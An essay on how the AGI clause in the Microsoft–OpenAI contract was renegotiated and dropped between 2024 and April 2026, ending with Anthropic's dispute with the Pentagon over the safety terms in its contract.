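Microsoft had far more access to OpenAI's secrets than an ordinary compute provider would have to a customer's. Its investment came with rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, was studying the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4.

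Even so, Microsoft struggled to find out how OpenAI's next important model, o1, worked. The model reasoned through a question before answering it, a process called *chain of thought*. The Information's *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* reports that in a video call in autumn 2024, Suleyman asked OpenAI staff to explain the process and was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft the documentation. Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?*, citing the New York Times, describes what seems to be the same call. In that account, Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee because he thought new technology was reaching Microsoft too slowly.

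Microsoft had legal rights to OpenAI's technology but did not get a prompt explanation of it. Suleyman was trying to make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back. A provider that wanted the same documents to check a safety condition could expect similar resistance.

The companies also had trouble with the definition of AGI. OpenAI had been working on a five-level measure of progress, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared to the levels used for self-driving cars. A year later, WIRED reported that an unpublished OpenAI paper on capability levels could complicate the negotiations with Microsoft. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarises that report, which described tension over the contract affecting OpenAI's research.

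A published capability scale could have weakened OpenAI's position. If a paper by OpenAI's own researchers had placed its best model on the second of five levels, and its board had declared AGI six months later, Microsoft's lawyers would have quoted the paper in court.

Papers stay unpublished for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the contract influenced what OpenAI released. But anyone drafting a safety condition should expect that if billions of dollars depend on a technical definition, the company's researchers may find it hard to publish freely about it.

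### The October 2025 agreement

By mid-2025, OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for turning its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and Microsoft wanted to keep using OpenAI's models even if OpenAI's board declared AGI. The companies announced a non-binding memorandum in a joint statement in September (Microsoft, 2025) and signed a full agreement in October.

OpenAI's summary lists these changes to the capability terms:

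- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
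- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

Alongside OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

Both companies benefited from the new terms. OpenAI got its new structure and more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion, and Nolan (2025) concluded that it kept most of what it valued in the partnership. Microsoft also no longer had to worry that a single vote by OpenAI's board would cut off its access to the next model.

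The clause was originally meant as a safety measure to keep AGI from Microsoft. Microsoft would now have AGI until 2032, so that purpose largely disappeared. In exchange, the summary lists "appropriate safety guardrails" without defining them or specifying who decides whether they are appropriate.

The expert panel improved one part of the trigger, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. However, the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* adds that it was unclear who would choose the members. The published process also began with a declaration by OpenAI, so the panel would apparently have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare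 it.

The panel would have had no role in the case of GPT-6 Astra either, even if these terms had still applied in September 2026. Astra's Critical rating was for hacking, and a model can be dangerous in that way long before it meets a definition of AGI such as outperforming people at most work.

The compute thresholds are a rare example of a compute limit in an agreement between a developer and its provider, but they restricted the provider, Microsoft. They were far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would not have affected Microsoft immediately. OpenAI would have had difficulty checking compliance, because Microsoft would train on its own machines and hold the records. The summary gives no reason for the thresholds, but they may have been meant mainly to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's work to overtake it.

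### February and April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed. OpenAI (2026) stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it remained the same.

Microsoft also kept its exclusive licence. Azure remained the only cloud for *stateless* access to OpenAI's models, in which the service keeps no memory of earlier requests. Stateless requests made through a joint project between OpenAI and Amazon would therefore have to run on Microsoft's machines.

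Exactly two months later, the companies replaced these terms. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

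The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and notes that The Verge does too. That is very likely right for the payments and the licence, which now have fixed end dates. It is less certain for the research rights and the compute thresholds, because the April summary mentions neither. If those terms are still in force, the expert panel might be as well.

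| Agreement or statement | AGI trigger | OpenAI's main gains | Microsoft's main gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A panel must verify AGI, and rights to models continue afterwards | Support for its new structure, and freedom to buy compute elsewhere | Access through 2032, freedom to pursue AGI, and $250 billion of Azure sales |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Public support for its partnership with Amazon | Confirmation that its exclusive rights still applied |
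| April 2026 | Apparently gone | Sales on any cloud, and a cap on its payments | No more payments to OpenAI, and income through 2030 that AGI cannot end |

### Why both companies might want a fixed date

Under the October terms, a lot of money still depended on the panel, because a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments. This example, with invented numbers, shows why both companies might prefer a fixed total.

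Suppose OpenAI expects to pay Microsoft $40 billion by 2030 if nobody verifies AGI, but only $20 billion if the panel verifies it halfway through. If both companies put the chance of verification at 25%, they expect payments of $35 billion on average. A fixed total of $35 billion would cost OpenAI the same on average and spare both companies a possible lawsuit over the meaning of AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI may disagree about the chance of AGI. If OpenAI thinks it is 50% and Microsoft thinks it is 10%, OpenAI expects to pay $30 billion and Microsoft expects to receive $38 billion. Neither would accept the other's figure, but adding another term to the deal could make agreement possible. If the right to sell on other clouds is worth $15 billion to OpenAI and costs Microsoft $5 billion, OpenAI would then pay up to $45 billion and Microsoft would accept $43 billion or more. This could explain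 why the April amendment dealt with cloud sales and payments together.

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. Microsoft's exclusive rights limited what OpenAI could sell through them, so loosening those rights was probably worth a lot to OpenAI. Microsoft could do so in return for income that no declaration of AGI could interrupt.

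This history shows that an ordinary commercial negotiation can remove a capability trigger from a contract before any finding arrives. Nobody had declared AGI, so this was not a waiver like the one in the running example, and it can't show what Microsoft and OpenAI would have done after a bad test result.

### Was the clause simply unworkable?

The companies might have dropped the clause because nobody could apply it, and there is good evidence for this. In a February 2025 podcast, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of claiming an AGI milestone. That August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. When the two men discussed the October agreement together, they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for reaching it.

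But the companies acted as though the definition could still work. In October 2025, two months after Altman's remark, they kept the trigger and added a panel to make it more credible. They publicly confirmed the trigger in February 2026 and replaced it in April, with no public sign that the panel had ever met, let alone failed to reach a decision.

Microsoft and OpenAI also seem to have been able to write other capability terms. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met "requisite capability criteria". The criteria are not public, so they may have been vague too. Still, if the only problem had been the meaning of AGI, the companies could have tried a narrower trigger, such as a score on a named test, but in April they chose calendar dates and a cap.

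The Decoder reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were already considering removing the clause as part of OpenAI's restructuring. This suggests that the clause's place in the wider deal mattered from the start.

Vagueness and bargaining probably worked together. The vague trigger made it easier for OpenAI to threaten an early declaration and gave Microsoft more reason to want the clause gone, so both could gain from a deal to remove it. Bargaining explains the timing better than vagueness does, because the definition was no vaguer in April than in February.

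### Who could object to the changes

The AGI clause was meant to serve the public, whose interest OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to represent. Microsoft's access to future models depended on a declaration by the nonprofit's board, but the board had difficulty overseeing the company. Natasha McCauley, a former director, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. Microsoft also knew little about the board. Nadella testified, according to The Next Web, that nobody warned him before the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023.

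David Schizer, a specialist in nonprofit governance, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it received in return. Piedmont Exedra notes that Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit held a stake in OpenAI worth about $200 billion, and asked whether a lack of money prevented the nonprofit from pursuing any part of its mission.

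The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. A verdict based on timing would be little evidence of whether the terms were fair to the nonprofit or safe for the public.

The nonprofit can use its $200 billion stake in OpenAI for charitable work, but it also becomes richer when OpenAI grows. This gives it a financial reason to approve terms that help the company, including terms that weaken a safety condition. The same conflict could arise in any contract that gives a veto to someone who represents the people at risk.

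### Anthropic's refusal to loosen its Pentagon contract

Anthropic refused to relax its safety terms in 2026, although the contract was not for compute. It had agreed in 2025 to supply Claude to the US Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, for up to $200 million. The contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human involved in the decision to kill. The department later asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful use" instead.

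Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* gives a detailed account, but he strongly supports Anthropic and relies partly on private sources. He says the department refused to let a private company tell the military what to do. The department offered to promise human oversight of AI systems "as appropriate", a phrase Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole. Late in the talks it was willing to drop most uses of the phrase, but it insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans.

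Anthropic was willing to loosen some restrictions, including those on certain foreign intelligence work, but would not give up its two main limits. It argued that it was only deciding what it would do with its own technology, and offered to help the department switch suppliers. Zvi adds that nobody had complained about Claude's performance or its refusing a legitimate request.

The talks failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own contract with the department the same day, a Friday, after three days of negotiation. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", subject to existing laws and policies on weapons and surveillance. The following Monday, Altman announced amendments that would prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Brad Carson, whom Zvi quotes, thought the new wording was an improvement but showed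 how a government lawyer could get around it by reading "surveillance" narrowly.

In early March 2026, a few days after Hegseth's move, Anthropic's original contract was still in force, though the government intended to end it within six months. Claude remained the only model working on the department's classified networks. Zvi thought the two sides could still settle, but feared that the government would try to destroy the company.

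In this dispute the developer, Anthropic, was the supplier, and its customer, the Pentagon, wanted fewer limits. The terms restricted how the Pentagon could use the model, regardless of what tests showed about its capabilities. The contract Anthropic was refusing was worth at most $200 million, which was small compared with its compute commitments, though the supply-chain label threatened much more of its business. A compute provider that refused to waive a safety condition could lose billions of dollars from one customer. Its refusal might also fail to stop the work, because the customer could switch providers, just as the Pentagon signed with another developer within a few days.
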